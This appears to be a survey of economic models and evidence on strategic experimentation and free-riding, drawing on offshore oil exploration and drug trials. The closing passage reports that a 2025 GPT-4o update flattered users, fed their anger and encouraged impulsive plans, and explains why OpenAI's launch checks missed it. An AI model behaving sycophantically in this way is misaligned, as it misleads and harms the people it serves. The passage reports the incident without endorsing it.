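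Competition makes each firm investigate less, since resources spent looking for harm don't help it win the market. Total investigation can still rise, because more firms are looking. In one example, a firm without rivals discovers the harm 47.5% of the time. With two firms, the chance that at least one discovers it is 52% if luck plays a large part in deciding who wins the market, 33% if luck matters less, and zero if it matters very little.

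Figueroa and colleagues assume that a firm can't hide what it finds. They expect that regulators would become more cautious if firms could hide their findings, and that firms might then investigate either less or more. A firm that knew its product was harmful would have a reason to keep quiet, unlike the agent in Example B, who lost nothing by reporting a breakdown.

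## Choosing a remedy

When members of a group wait for one another to experiment, they need a reason to try more. Most remedies for this hesitation would make a group more reckless if its failures hurt other people, and such a group may need a reason to try less. There are more remedies for hesitation than for recklessness, and the least demanding one requires neither money nor an outside enforcer.

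### If anyone stops, everyone stops

In a Markov equilibrium, nobody punishes an agent for using the safe option while others try the risky one. Hörner and colleagues let agents respond to one another's past behaviour. The agents agree to try the risky option at full effort until their belief that it is good falls to a set level. If anyone uses the safe option before then, they all switch to it at all but the most optimistic beliefs. A random draw that everyone can see determines when they resume.

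An agent can then no longer stop experimenting for long while the others continue, because if it stops, they all stop. It therefore weighs the cost of its own trial against the information from all $N$ trials, as a group deciding jointly would.

The threat works only if the agents believe it and carrying it out would leave them worse off. Both conditions hold when results come gradually. Suppose the belief is just above the joint cut-off. One more day's results will move it only slightly, so it will almost certainly stay below the lone agent's cut-off, where each agent is content to rest if the others do. The agents can therefore carry out the threat. Doing so would leave them worse off because the day's results are as likely to be encouraging as discouraging, and an encouraging result would have kept the group going. Hörner and colleagues prove that such an agreement can bring the agents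 as close as they like to the joint optimum, provided they can react quickly enough.

In Example A, the threat doesn't work near the stopping point, where the group most needs it. The others can't punish a shirker if the trials fail, because they were about to rest anyway, or after a success, because everyone then uses the good option regardless. The agreement therefore can't extend the trials past $1/3$, but it removes the slowdown above it. From even odds, two agents do as well as the pair who couldn't see each other's effort. Four agents finish in less than two years and each expects 1.210, compared with 1.152 without the agreement and 1.267 if they united.

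Successes that leave some doubt fall between these cases. The agents can reach the joint optimum if a success at the joint cut-off would still leave the belief below the lone agent's cut-off. In Keller and Rady's example, a success at the joint cut-off of 0.128 raises the belief to 0.31, above the lone agent's cut-off of 0.162, so the best agreement falls short of the joint optimum. With $N$ agents, it always falls short unless bad options succeed more than $1/N$ times as often as good ones. In Hörner and colleagues' five-agent example, a lone agent stops experimenting when the belief falls to 0.455, a united group at 0.270, and agents under the best agreement at 0.399.

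If a faint gradual signal accompanies those same successes, the agents can in theory go all the way down to about 0.27. The signal in their example is so weak that one agent relying on it alone would need an average of about 600 units of time to reach odds of 20 to 1. So little information seems unlikely to transform a real group's behaviour. The result depends on agents revising their choices almost continuously, and Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that small steps and sudden jumps don't differ in kind when the gaps between decisions are fixed. For companies that review their plans once a year, how much they learn in a typical year is probably a better guide than whether the news arrives smoothly.

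Their proofs do not cover breakdowns. In 2016, Hörner and Skrzypacz described efficiency in that case as an established result, but the later paper only conjectures it. The conjecture is plausible because, just below the united pair's starting point in Example B, neither a breakdown nor a quiet day would make a lone agent willing to start, so a threat to stay away would remain believable.

An agreement of this kind also requires every agent to see who is experimenting and what happened. The agents must settle on it together, because other patterns of behaviour are equally stable but leave each agent no better off than it would be alone.

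### Shutting out those who leave

The threat fails in Example A because a shirker still benefits from its neighbour's success. Agents who control their own results can take that benefit away. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, propose a procedure for this. It could apply to hospitals running trials or software agents working on similar tasks.

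In each round, the members work out whether they expect to do better by staying in the group or working alone. Those who stay make the trials the group's plan assigns them. They then show one another which option they used, and only those who followed the plan exchange results. If agents exchanged results before this check, one of them could take the easy option, collect what the others had learned and then leave.

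Barnea and colleagues prove that no agent gains by departing from this procedure while the others follow it. The agents also keep the benefit of their numbers. With a standard learning rule, $m$ agents choosing among $K$ options for $T$ rounds each expect to fall short of always using the best option by an amount of order

$$\frac{K\log T}{m\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the next. Working alone, each would expect a shortfall about $m$ times as large. In the full version, the members look for the largest subgroup that would want to continue, which can take a great deal of computation. A simpler version with the same guarantee disbands the group as soon as one member leaves.

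In Example A, at a belief of 0.3, resting saves North 0.4 but forfeits the 0.3 that its own trial was worth and, now, the 0.3 that South's trial was worth to it. North therefore keeps working, and the pair can continue until the belief falls to the joint cut-off of $1/4$. But South would have to hide its choices as well as its results, because its steady use of the risky option would reveal a success. The procedure also requires proof of what each agent did and found, which Barnea and colleagues assume the environment supplies.

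A rule that makes withdrawal permanent works in much the same way. It prevents the short rests that undermined the joint plan in Example A. An agent that leaves for the safe option gets 1 per decade forever and can't return even if a neighbour succeeds. An agent that stays with the joint plan expects at least 1 at every belief down to $1/4$, so it has no reason to leave early. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that the joint optimum is therefore an equilibrium when withdrawal is irreversible.

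The rule making a decision permanent must apply to withdrawal, not adoption. If adopting a new product is permanent, people have more reason to wait, as Frick and Ishii's consumers did. Agents also need to see one another's results. When they could see only who had left, permanent exit kept them on a bad option for ten extra years.

Both forms of exclusion are hard to justify after a success, because South gains nothing by keeping North from a drug that works, and North's patients would suffer. A health authority would probably share the drug, and if North expects that, the threat of exclusion no longer deters it. Companies can exclude each other more credibly, for example by licensing a discovery only to those who helped pay for the search.

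### Paying for trials

A subsidy can reward an agent for what its trial is worth to the others. At the joint cut-off for two agents in Example A, a trial costs 0.5 per decade and is worth 0.25 to each of them, so the subsidy should be 0.25. For four agents, the trial costs $2/3$ and is worth $1/6$ to each, so the subsidy should be $1/2$. In general, the subsidy at the joint cut-off covers $(N-1)/N$ of the cost.

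If the government pays two agents this flat rate until the first success, they keep trying until the belief reaches $1/4$. But trying still costs each agent 0.25 at that belief, and each would rather the other bore the cost. So they work at full effort only until the belief falls to 0.345, and then slow down.

Sharing the costs solves this problem too. Suppose each agent pays $1/N$ of the cost of every trial, whoever makes it. In the notation used earlier, its payoff is

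$$u(p) = s + (K_o + k)\left[b(p,u) - \frac{c(p)}{N}\right].$$

The agent wants to try whenever $Nb$ exceeds $c$, which is also the united group's condition. It can no longer free-ride by resting, because it pays for its neighbour's trials as well as its own. This remedy works for any kind of news.

The table compares these remedies for two agents in Example A who start from even odds.

| Arrangement | Full effort ends at | Trying ends at | Chance of missing a good option |
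|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.456 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All stop if one stops | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Flat subsidy of 0.25 | 0.345 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Exclusion, permanent exit or shared costs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The agents must share the whole difference between the risky and safe options, not just the damage. In Example B, a bad machine does damage of 2 per decade and saves its user the safe machine's cost of 1. If three agents split the damage but each keeps its own saving, the user of a bad machine loses only $2/3$ from the damage and saves 1, so it gains by running the machine even when everyone knows it is bad.

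A government that offers subsidies usually knows less about a project's prospects than the firms do. Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with “If” and “When” Uncertainty*, look for subsidies that work whatever the firms believe. In their model, the government can reimburse part of a firm's spending, require a minimum amount of research, or pay an unconditional grant until one of the firms succeeds.

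Suppose two firms are looking for an invention that may be impossible. As in the earlier race, work costs each firm \$1 million a year and takes a year on average to succeed if the invention is possible. The winner earns \$5 million, the other firm gains \$2 million by imitating it, and customers gain \$3 million. Because the total gain is \$10 million, the firms should continue until the probability they assign to the invention being possible falls to $1/10$. Without intervention, they slow down and then stop when it reaches $1/5$.

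With a discount rate of 10% a year, the formulas give each firm an unconditional grant of \$200,000 a year and reimburse 70% of its research spending. The grant removes the incentive to free-ride because it ends when either firm succeeds. Losing it costs a firm \$2 million in present value, exactly what the firm would gain by imitating its rival, so neither firm gains by waiting for the other. A firm that wins is better off by \$3 million and pays \$300,000 a year for its research, so it stops researching at $0.3/3 = 1/10$.

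Neither payment depends on how promising the project is. If the invention is impossible, the government pays the grants forever, which is a problem because taxes usually cost society more than they raise. Besanko and colleagues therefore consider a cautious government that chooses the policy with the best worst case. It pays no unconditional grants and only matches spending. If each dollar of subsidy costs society an extra 25 cents, it reimburses at most 44% of that spending. At that rate the firms stop at $1/9$, close to the right point, but they again slow down and wait for each other. Letting them plan their research together would make them work faster and for longer, with a lower rate of reimbursement.

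Other subsidies can backfire. An overly generous subsidy rate keeps firms working on a hopeless project. A grant that requires a lone firm to do a minimum amount of research leads the firm to stop spending its own money sooner, because the public money already gives it a chance at the prize. Some studies have found that subsidies increase private research, and others that they replace it. Besanko and colleagues suggest that such studies need to distinguish between these subsidy designs.

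### Withholding results

When each person chooses only once, someone who sees all the results can influence people's choices by deciding what to tell them. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, have in mind services such as Waze, which recommends routes to drivers and learns from their journeys.

In one example, drivers choose between a familiar route with a fixed payoff between $-1$ and 5 and an unfamiliar one with a fixed payoff between $-5$ and 5. All values in each range are equally likely. The first driver takes the familiar route because it is worth 2 on average, compared with 0 for the other. If everyone learns the first driver's payoff, the second driver tries the unfamiliar route only if that payoff was negative, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries it.

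The service could instead tell the second driver only which route to take, and recommend the unfamiliar one whenever the first driver's payoff was below 1. In those cases the familiar route is worth 0 on average, the same as the unfamiliar one, so the driver is willing to follow the advice. The chance that the second driver tries the unfamiliar route doubles to one in three.

The service can get the third driver to test the unfamiliar route in more cases than it could with the second, because a recommendation to take that route may now mean that the second driver tried it and found it better. The third driver is therefore willing to try it when the first payoff was anywhere up to 2.46, and by the sixth driver the service can have tested the route in every case. (Kremer and colleagues print 3.23 for the third driver and end the testing with the fourth, but their own condition gives the figures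 used here.) Only these few early drivers take a risk for the others, so the average loss per driver becomes negligible as the number of drivers grows.

The method fails if even the worst result on the familiar route would beat the average result on the other route, because no recommendation could then persuade a driver to switch. It also works only if drivers can't see the results for themselves. A driver who tries the routes many times gathers their own evidence, so the service gradually loses its advantage.

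How often can an adviser recommend something without good evidence? Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, answer this with a film platform that serves one audience today and another tomorrow. If $p$ is the chance that a film is good, $c$ is the lowest chance at which people will watch it, and $\rho$ is the chance that the platform's own research proves a good film good, the largest share of today's audience to whom it can recommend an unproven film is

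$$\hat\alpha = \frac{(1-c)\rho p}{c(1-\rho p) - p(1-\rho)}.$$

If $p = 0.4$, $c = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, then $\hat\alpha = 1/6$. Out of 100 such films, the platform proves four good and recommends them to everyone. It recommends each of the other 96 to one viewer in six. Each viewer therefore receives 20 recommendations, four for the proven films and 16 for others, and six of those 16 are good. That makes ten good films out of 20, which is just enough to make the viewer watch. If the platform recommended every film to everyone, nobody would follow its advice because it would be worthless. Without its own research, the platform couldn't persuade anyone to try an unproven film.

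This is worthwhile if tomorrow's audience matters at least two thirds as much as today's. In the full model, the platform recommends an unproven product to few people at first, then to more as its advice becomes more credible, and stops when it judges the product too unlikely to be good. Such a policy may be tolerable for films, but a doctor who recommended an unproven drug this way would be deceiving patients who had no chance to consent.

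People who can choose when to act pose a different problem, because they have a reason to wait for news. Knoepfle and Salmi recommend publishing bad news at once and delaying good news. Bad news prevents a mistake, while good news only leads people to do sooner what they were already willing to do, so delaying it does little harm and makes waiting less attractive. Doctors running medical trials often follow a similar rule, reporting harmful effects immediately and benefits at a set date. In Knoepfle and Salmi's model, everyone gains from this policy, though it can lead to too much experimentation.

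Partners in a joint project can also agree on a period of silence, like the eleven-year one described earlier. Hörner and Skrzypacz cite Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2016), who show that such a blackout is the best policy within a certain class, and Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2011) on the best deadline for a joint project.

Deadlines work by removing each partner's hope that the other will do the work later. In the earlier example, where a success was worth ten times the cost of a year's full effort, two partners who hid their effort each worked at half speed when their belief was 0.2. On the last day before a deadline, each would work at full speed at that belief, because a day's work would be worth twice its cost. But a deadline is hard to keep for the same reason. If the partners' belief is still 0.2 when it arrives, they must abandon a project whose next day of work is worth twice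 its cost, and both will want an extension.

### When agents try too much

If outsiders bear part of the damage from a breakdown, the direct remedy is to make the agents liable for all of it. In the first changed version of Example B, full liability stops two agents from starting too early but does not correct their free-riding. They start at $q = 0.716$ instead of 0.75. Combining full liability with cost-sharing would correct both errors.

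A court can't collect more than an agent owns. A firm whose assets cover three quarters of the damage will behave as if it were liable for only three quarters, and two such firms start at 0.834. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk and charge for it. Liability fails when a disaster ends the game for everyone, because nobody is left to sue or to pay.

A tax can charge agents for the danger before any disaster happens. In one version with four agents, a disaster costs each of them 100 per decade forever. If there is a 2% chance that the machines are bad and the others are going ahead, an agent that joins them adds 0.4 to the expected loss of every agent, including itself. A tax of 1.2, equal to the expected harm to the other three, raises the agent's own cost to 1.6. This is more than the 1 it saves by giving up the safe machine, so it stops. But the regulator has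 to estimate the danger to set the tax, whereas under liability the agents make their own estimates.

With permits, a regulator doesn't have to set a price, but letting only some agents use the risky machine can be worse than letting them all use it. Suppose the chance is 1%, low enough for all four to use the risky machine. Their expected losses then total 3.2, compared with 4 if they all use the safe machine. If the regulator allows only one to use the risky machine, the total is about 5, because the other three pay for safe machines while the single risky machine still exposes everyone to more than half the expected loss from four. In this example, the regulator does better to allow everyone or no one.

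Staged permission is more promising if agents can run tests small enough that a failure is survivable, but it works only if such tests can reveal the danger. At a 5% chance that the machines are bad, the four agents should not go ahead. Suppose they can run contained tests in which a bad machine breaks down at the usual rate of once per decade, but a breakdown causes a loss of only 2. About 14 machine-years without a breakdown would lower the chance to 1.25%, at which point the group should go ahead. Running four tests at once would take less than four years.

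Staging can also bring free-riding back. If one agent's clean test record earns permission for all, each would rather let the others test. Requiring every agent to produce its own record makes them do the same work four times. Sharing the cost of the tests avoids both problems, so a regulator might reasonably subsidise testing and tax full use of the same machine.

Subsidising full use would be harmful here. The subsidy of 0.5 that suited four hesitant agents in Example A would raise the chance at which all four may go ahead from 5% to 7.5%. At 7.5%, each would expect a cost of 6, compared with 1 for the safe machine. Making withdrawal permanent would also be harmful, because it discourages agents from leaving an option they should give up.

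The agreement that everyone stops if anyone does is an exception, as long as the damage falls only on its members. At a 2% chance of a bad machine, each of the four agents expects a cost of 1.6 if they all go ahead and 1 if they all stop. An agent that stopped alone would give up its saving and still be exposed to the others' machines, but under the agreement the others must stop too. They would have reason to comply, because each prefers the safe machine when everyone else is using it. If the damage falls on outsiders, the agreement makes matters worse, as other kinds of cooperation do.

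## Testing the predictions in oil drilling, drug trials and the laboratory

Subsidies, deadlines and shared costs are worthwhile only if agents wait for one another and lose enough by waiting. Offshore oil drilling is a good place to check this because governments record who may drill each patch of seabed, when they drill and what they find. Economists can therefore see how companies respond to their neighbours' drilling and its results.

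### Waiting for the neighbours in the Gulf of Mexico

*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies 2,255 leases that the US government sold off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979. Nobody had drilled in these areas before the sales, so companies had only seismic surveys to guide their bids. If a buyer didn't start exploring within five years, the lease went back to the government. Exploring an unproductive lease cost about \$1.5 million on average (in 1972 dollars), and only half of the explored leases went into production. Neighbouring leases often share the same geology, so a company that waited for its neighbour's result might avoid drilling a dry hole.

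Hendricks and Porter work out how much waiting to expect from two companies with neighbouring leases. A well takes about three months, so they divide the five years into twenty quarters. Drilling now is worth about \$3.65 million, based on the average for leases that companies drilled. At an interest rate of 1% a quarter, a quarter's delay therefore costs about \$36,500. If the neighbour drills in the meantime, the company has roughly an even chance of avoiding a \$1.5 million mistake, and that chance is worth \$750,000. The cost of waiting equals the expected gain when the neighbour has about a 5% chance of drilling in any one quarter.

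If both companies drill at that rate, there is a 15% chance that neither has started when the last quarter arrives. Both then drill in that quarter because they have nothing left to wait for. A single owner of both leases would instead drill one immediately and decide about the other after seeing the result.

The model therefore predicts a burst of drilling just before leases expire, which is what the records show. The table uses Hendricks and Porter's counts to give the share of still unexplored leases that companies began to explore in each year.

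| Leases sold together in one area | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| More than 20 | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

In the quarterly figures for all areas together, the rate peaks in the twentieth quarter, the last of the lease.

Companies drill their best leases first, which explains the early decline but can't explain the rise at the end, when the remaining leases are the least promising. Companies that drilled in the final year struck oil or gas less often and found smaller deposits than those that drilled earlier. In every year companies tended to drill the leases they had bid more for, but this tendency weakened over time. Once Hendricks and Porter allow for other information, such as the bids and drilling on nearby leases, a company's own bid no longer helps predict whether it would drill in the fifth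 year. About a quarter of the leases were never explored, although companies had paid an average of \$2.86 million for them.

If the companies had been following a joint plan, they should have finished exploring early, especially where there were few leases. But in 23 of the 30 areas with more than twenty leases, companies were still starting on new leases in the fifth year. This was true of only a third of the areas with ten or fewer leases, and Hendricks and Porter accept that neighbours may have coordinated in the smallest areas.

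Companies had legal ways to cooperate. Most of them could bid jointly, and the government encouraged them to share the revenue from any pool of oil under several leases. But only 383 of the 2,255 leases came under such an agreement, and these agreements covered common pools, not the wider areas where drilling one well helps predict what another will find. Hendricks and Porter suggest that a company planning its exploration with a neighbour would have had to reveal how it interpreted seismic data, losing an advantage in the next auction.

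The strongest rival explanation is the deadline itself, since a company short of rigs or money would leave its least promising leases until the last moment even if it ignored its neighbours. Waiting for a better oil price is a less likely motive, because prices hardly moved for most of the period. If companies were waiting for information, they should have responded strongly to what their neighbours found, but the results are mixed. Companies were more likely to drill where others had already drilled a lot, but the number of successes among those wells mattered less than Hendricks and Porter expected. They suggest that companies may have heard about successes late. The leases are good evidence that companies waited, but weaker evidence that they did so to learn from their neighbours.

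Companies also had a reason to drill sooner. Lin (2019) points out in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?* that neighbours in the Gulf affect one another through extraction as well as information, because a company can draw oil from a pool that extends under the next lease. Where this mattered, companies would have waited less than if information had been the only effect.

### What the waiting cost in the North Sea

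The Gulf study shows when companies drilled but not how much they lost because of that timing. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, tries to measure the loss in the northern North Sea between 1964 and 1990. British rules made companies split the profit from a shared reservoir, which removed most of the reason to hurry.

The government licensed the seabed in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and required little drilling in return. A company that drilled a well owned the data for about five years, after which the government published it. About one in five wells struck oil, and companies drilled ten on average before they built a production platform. Success on one block was moderately correlated with success on the next (0.47), but hardly at all with success on a block three away. Because a single well revealed very little,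 this setting is much closer to the games with inconclusive news than to Example A.

Hodgson first shows that companies learned from both their own wells and their rivals'. A company's first successful well on a block raised its chance of drilling there again in any given month by about 2.5 percentage points, while a fourth success made no difference. Rivals' wells had between a fifth and a half as much effect as the company's own.

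There are also signs of free-riding. Companies explored a block more readily when they held more of the blocks around it, and so had fewer neighbours to learn from. This could be because they collected licences where they expected to find oil, but that would not so easily explain why they explored less after the government licensed nearby blocks to other companies. Hodgson wanted to account for the licences each company had applied for, but the data were not available.

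To measure the loss from waiting, Hodgson builds a model in which each company decides every month whether to drill and where. Companies learn some of their rivals' results before the official release, through shared contractors, data sales or the visible activity around a successful well. The model fits the drilling record best if companies see 64% of results early. Hodgson then changes one feature of the model at a time and simulates the industry again.

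| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Industry surplus, billions of 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies behave as estimated | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 |
| Companies expect to learn nothing from rivals' future wells | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 |
| Companies see every result but keep their old plans | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 |
| Companies share results and maximise their joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 |

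In the second simulation, companies have no reason to wait for each other, so they explore about a year and a half sooner and the surplus rises by 52%. In the third, they drill fewer wells on blocks that a rival already knows to be poor. The last row is the closest result in the field to a joint optimum, and it is consistent with the theory. Companies acting together would have drilled about 40% more wells than they did separately and earned nearly twice as much.

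The second simulation only measures the size of the problem. No one could adopt it as a policy, because the companies in it wrongly believe that nobody else will ever drill.

That measurement has also changed a good deal. In 2019 an earlier version of the paper, *Information externalities, free riding, and optimal exploration in the UK oil industry*, put the delay at about one year, the gain from ending free-riding at 31% and the gain from perfect information at 38%. The 2024 version puts the two gains at 52% and 24% respectively, reversing their order. Both versions found substantial losses from free-riding and from imperfect information, but it would be unwise to rely on either set of percentages.

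Oil prices are the main rival explanation here. They swung widely after 1973, so a company might have delayed a well in the hope of a better price. Hodgson simulates companies that expect prices to stay constant, and concludes that price uncertainty cost much less than free-riding. However, the paper gives identical figures for this simulation and another about the location of licences, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

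### Should companies have to publish their results sooner?

The five-year rule on well data is a compromise between wasted wells and delayed drilling. If the government published results sooner, companies would drill fewer wells in places that a rival knew to be dry, but they would have more reason to wait.

Hodgson simulates waiting periods from zero to ten years. Abolishing the period reduces the number of exploration wells by about 2.5%, because companies wait more. But each well leads to 11.6% more development, because companies choose better places to drill. The surplus, now discounted to 1964, rises by 28%, from \$5.35 billion to \$6.85 billion. Lengthening the period to seven and a half years also raises it, but by less. Both alternatives are better than the five years that the government negotiated with the oil companies, which wanted to keep their data to themselves.

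The case for immediate publication is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Hodgson simulates an industry in which companies see every result immediately and adjust their plans accordingly, which appears to be the same policy. The surplus in that simulation is only \$4.72 billion, less than under the five-year rule. The trade-off between waiting and waste seems real, but these simulations don't settle whether a regulator should publish results sooner or later. The rule also has limited influence, because companies learn most of one another's results before the government publishes them.

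### What a company does when a rival's drug fails

When a rival's drug fails, a drug company has one reason to continue developing its own and one reason to stop. With one fewer competitor, its drug would earn more if it worked. But if the failed drug acted on the body in the same way, the company's drug is now less likely to work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separates these two effects by sorting rivals by target disease and biological mechanism.

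The data cover 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. All had reached phase II, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compares the rate at which companies dropped projects in the six months after a rival's failure with the rate for projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose companies had received no such news.

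| The rival's failed drug | What the failure changes | Effect on the rate at which companies drop their own project |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, different mechanism | Less competition | None that could be detected |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Doubt about the mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, same mechanism | Less competition and more doubt | 109% higher |

On average, then, companies respond more to what they learn from a competitor's failure than to the reduced competition. But in diseases with few rival projects or few approved drugs, companies were less likely to abandon their own drugs after a drug with a different mechanism failed.

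Companies drop about 1.2% of these projects in an average quarter. Even at twice that rate, a project has about a 95% chance of surviving the six months after its closest rival fails. Most companies evidently treat such a failure as one piece of evidence among several. Phase II failures had no detectable effect on projects that had already reached phase III, the larger trials that follow, presumably because the companies running those projects had better evidence of their own.

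Occasionally one failure does end several projects. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited epacadostat's failure as the reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained in a \$1.25 billion acquisition.

Two drugs with the same mechanism might fail at about the same time because neither works, even if their owners never hear of each other. But Krieger finds no rise before the rival's announcement in the rate at which companies drop projects, and he gets similar results from projects that were less likely to have been failing anyway. His finding that the effect is about as large for projects that entered phase II well before or well after the failed rival seems more persuasive, because if the drugs were failing only for the same reason,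 the effect should be concentrated among projects that entered at about the same time.

This evidence doesn't show that drug companies free-ride. Krieger assumes that they don't delay trials to see how rivals fare, because waiting uses up patent life. One of his results even suggests that rivals' trials encourage companies to start their own. Companies with many rivals testing the same mechanism drop their projects about 24% more often than companies with few, and Krieger takes this as a sign that the companies with many rivals start weaker projects. Starting a trial is less of a commitment if rivals' results will soon show whether the mechanism works.

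Krieger estimates that if companies had ignored one another's failures, they would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, which would have cost more than \$2 billion.

### When companies had to report their failures

Companies can learn from a rival's failed trial only if they hear about it. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines phase II trials that companies completed between 2010 and 2016. Within two years, companies had reported results for 85% of the successful trials but only 60% of the unsuccessful ones, which include inconclusive trials and those that stopped early. We would expect this gap if companies hid dead ends from their rivals, though they may also have had little interest in writing up failed trials. The law at the time didn't require them to publish results for drugs that never won approval.

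In 2017 a new US rule required companies to report the results of most trials within a year of completion, whether or not the drug won approval. The share of trials with reported results rose to 75% for unsuccessful trials and 92% for successful ones. Companies reported many of the failures just as the one-year deadline arrived, so the rule almost certainly caused the increase.

At about the same time, drug development slowed. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. Companies followed nearly 70% of phase I trials with another trial within a year before the rule, but fewer than half after it. Cancer trials that had been running for two years were recruiting at fewer than four sites on average, down from about eight.

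Cunningham and colleagues suspect that companies had begun to wait for one another's results. They acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't prove this, since trials may have become more expensive or changed in other ways. International standards for running trials changed at almost the same time, although the researchers consider those changes too minor to matter. The Covid-19 pandemic is another possible explanation, since many trials that began in 2018 or 2019 would still have been running in 2020.

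After the rule took effect, companies became less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. There was no such pattern before 2017, when the results might never have appeared. This change is harder to attribute to rising costs, which would not make companies hold back at those times in particular.

How large a slowdown should the rule have caused? In the simplest model that Cunningham and colleagues consider, two companies choose whether to run a trial now or later, and each may see the other's result if it waits. A company is content to go first or to wait only if

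$$\gamma\alpha = \frac{(1-\delta)V}{\delta G},$$

where $\gamma$ is the chance that the other company goes first, $\alpha$ the chance that its result becomes public, $V$ the expected profit from a trial, $G$ the gain from seeing the other's result beforehand and $\delta$ the value today of a dollar in the next period. The rule changed only $\alpha$, so $\gamma$ must fall in proportion as $\alpha$ rises. For phase II trials as a whole, the share with results published within two years rose from 68% to 78%, and this should have made companies about 13% less likely to go first. The share of phase I trials with a prompt successor fell by more than a quarter. The model is far too simple to give a precise forecast, and companies may have expected more disclosure than they got, but the gap suggests that free-riding wasn't the only cause.

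Some of the waiting may not be free-riding on information about the drug. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company may also wait to find out whether a rival has already captured the market, and that better disclosure encourages this too. Their figures on new trials show both motives. Companies became more likely to start a phase II trial of their own after drugs with the same mechanism had succeeded, and less likely after those drugs had failed. For drugs competing in the same class of treatment, companies became less likely to start a trial after a rival's success and more likely after its failure.

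### Games in the laboratory

An economist studying oil or drug companies has to guess what each company believed and when it learned of the others' results, whereas a laboratory experimenter controls both. In *Bandits in the Lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had volunteers play the game in which a single success settles the question. The players' behavior was consistent with free-riding on each other's trials. They also switched often between the options, and sometimes one of them experimented alone while the others watched.

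This behaviour is much closer to the game's Markov equilibria, in which players take turns and do not follow simple cut-offs, than to the more profitable agreement in which everyone stops if anyone does. Hörner and colleagues, including Klein, report that the experiment is evidence against people behaving as that agreement describes. Nobody knows why the players did not reach it.

People also take turns because it seems fair, so the resemblance may be partly a coincidence. The lengths of the turns could help separate the two explanations. In the North and South example, the last turn is about five times as long as the one before it, while people who alternate out of fairness would probably choose turns of similar length. The test is imperfect because the theory also allows equilibria with more frequent swaps, which would look quite fair.

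Information cascades have a longer history in the laboratory. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had each player look at one ball drawn from one of two urns, then publicly guess which urn it came from. A ball indicated the right urn two times out of three. When the early guesses favoured one urn, later players had good reason to follow them whatever ball they had seen, and cascades formed in most of these cases. But a player who knew nothing of Bayes' rule and just followed the majority would often have made the same guesses.

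Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 experiments of this kind and found that when players would have done better to follow the others and disregard their own signal, most of them stuck with their signal. On average, players went against their signal only if the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

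Cascades are supposed to begin at almost exactly that strength of evidence. In Anderson and Holt's game, when a player sees two people choose one urn and then draws a ball that points to the other, the odds are two to one in favor of the urn the others chose. If people hesitate to follow the others at that point, cascades will start later than the theory predicts and will rest on more evidence. Players who stick with their own ball give up some money, but later players learn more from their choices, much as they do from the few people in Banerjee's restaurant example who are known to ignore the crowd.

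### Breakdowns and harm to outsiders

All of these studies concern trials in which agents are mainly waiting for a success. A drug failure is bad news, but a phase II trial has a planned end and then gives a result, whereas airlines use an aircraft battery more and more widely as long as nothing goes wrong. The distinctive predictions about breakdowns therefore remain untested: that agents start too late, that they experiment more the longer they go without a breakdown, that larger groups will start at somewhat worse odds, and that a weak piece of free information can leave everyone worse off. Field data on the first prediction will be scarce because untried options leave no records, but an experimenter could test it by giving players Example B with a range of starting odds.

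The studies also don't measure harm to anyone outside the group. Hodgson's surplus is the revenue of the companies and the government minus the cost of exploration and production. It leaves out damage from oil spills, which makes the simulations with the most drilling look better than they should. The welfare measure in Cunningham and colleagues' model includes what patients gain from new drugs, but not the harm they may suffer in trials. Both sets of estimates can therefore show that a group experimented less than was best for its members (or, with drugs, for future patients), but not that it experimented less than was best for everybody.

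A laboratory could test this too, by making a bystander pay for part of each breakdown. In the first changed version of Example B, two players who bear only three quarters of the damage should start when the chance that the machine is bad is as high as 83%, compared with 72% if they bear all of it. Real players might well be more careful than that, because many people are reluctant to hurt a stranger in the same room. An experiment with volunteers could not show whether companies would be more careful too.

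## What AI developers learn from one another's deployments

Releasing an AI system is a trial that other companies can learn from, because some faults appear only once many people use the system. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others are building systems of the same general kind. How much each can learn from the others' releases depends on who sees the results and how similar the systems are.

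In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks didn't catch this fault. The update did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

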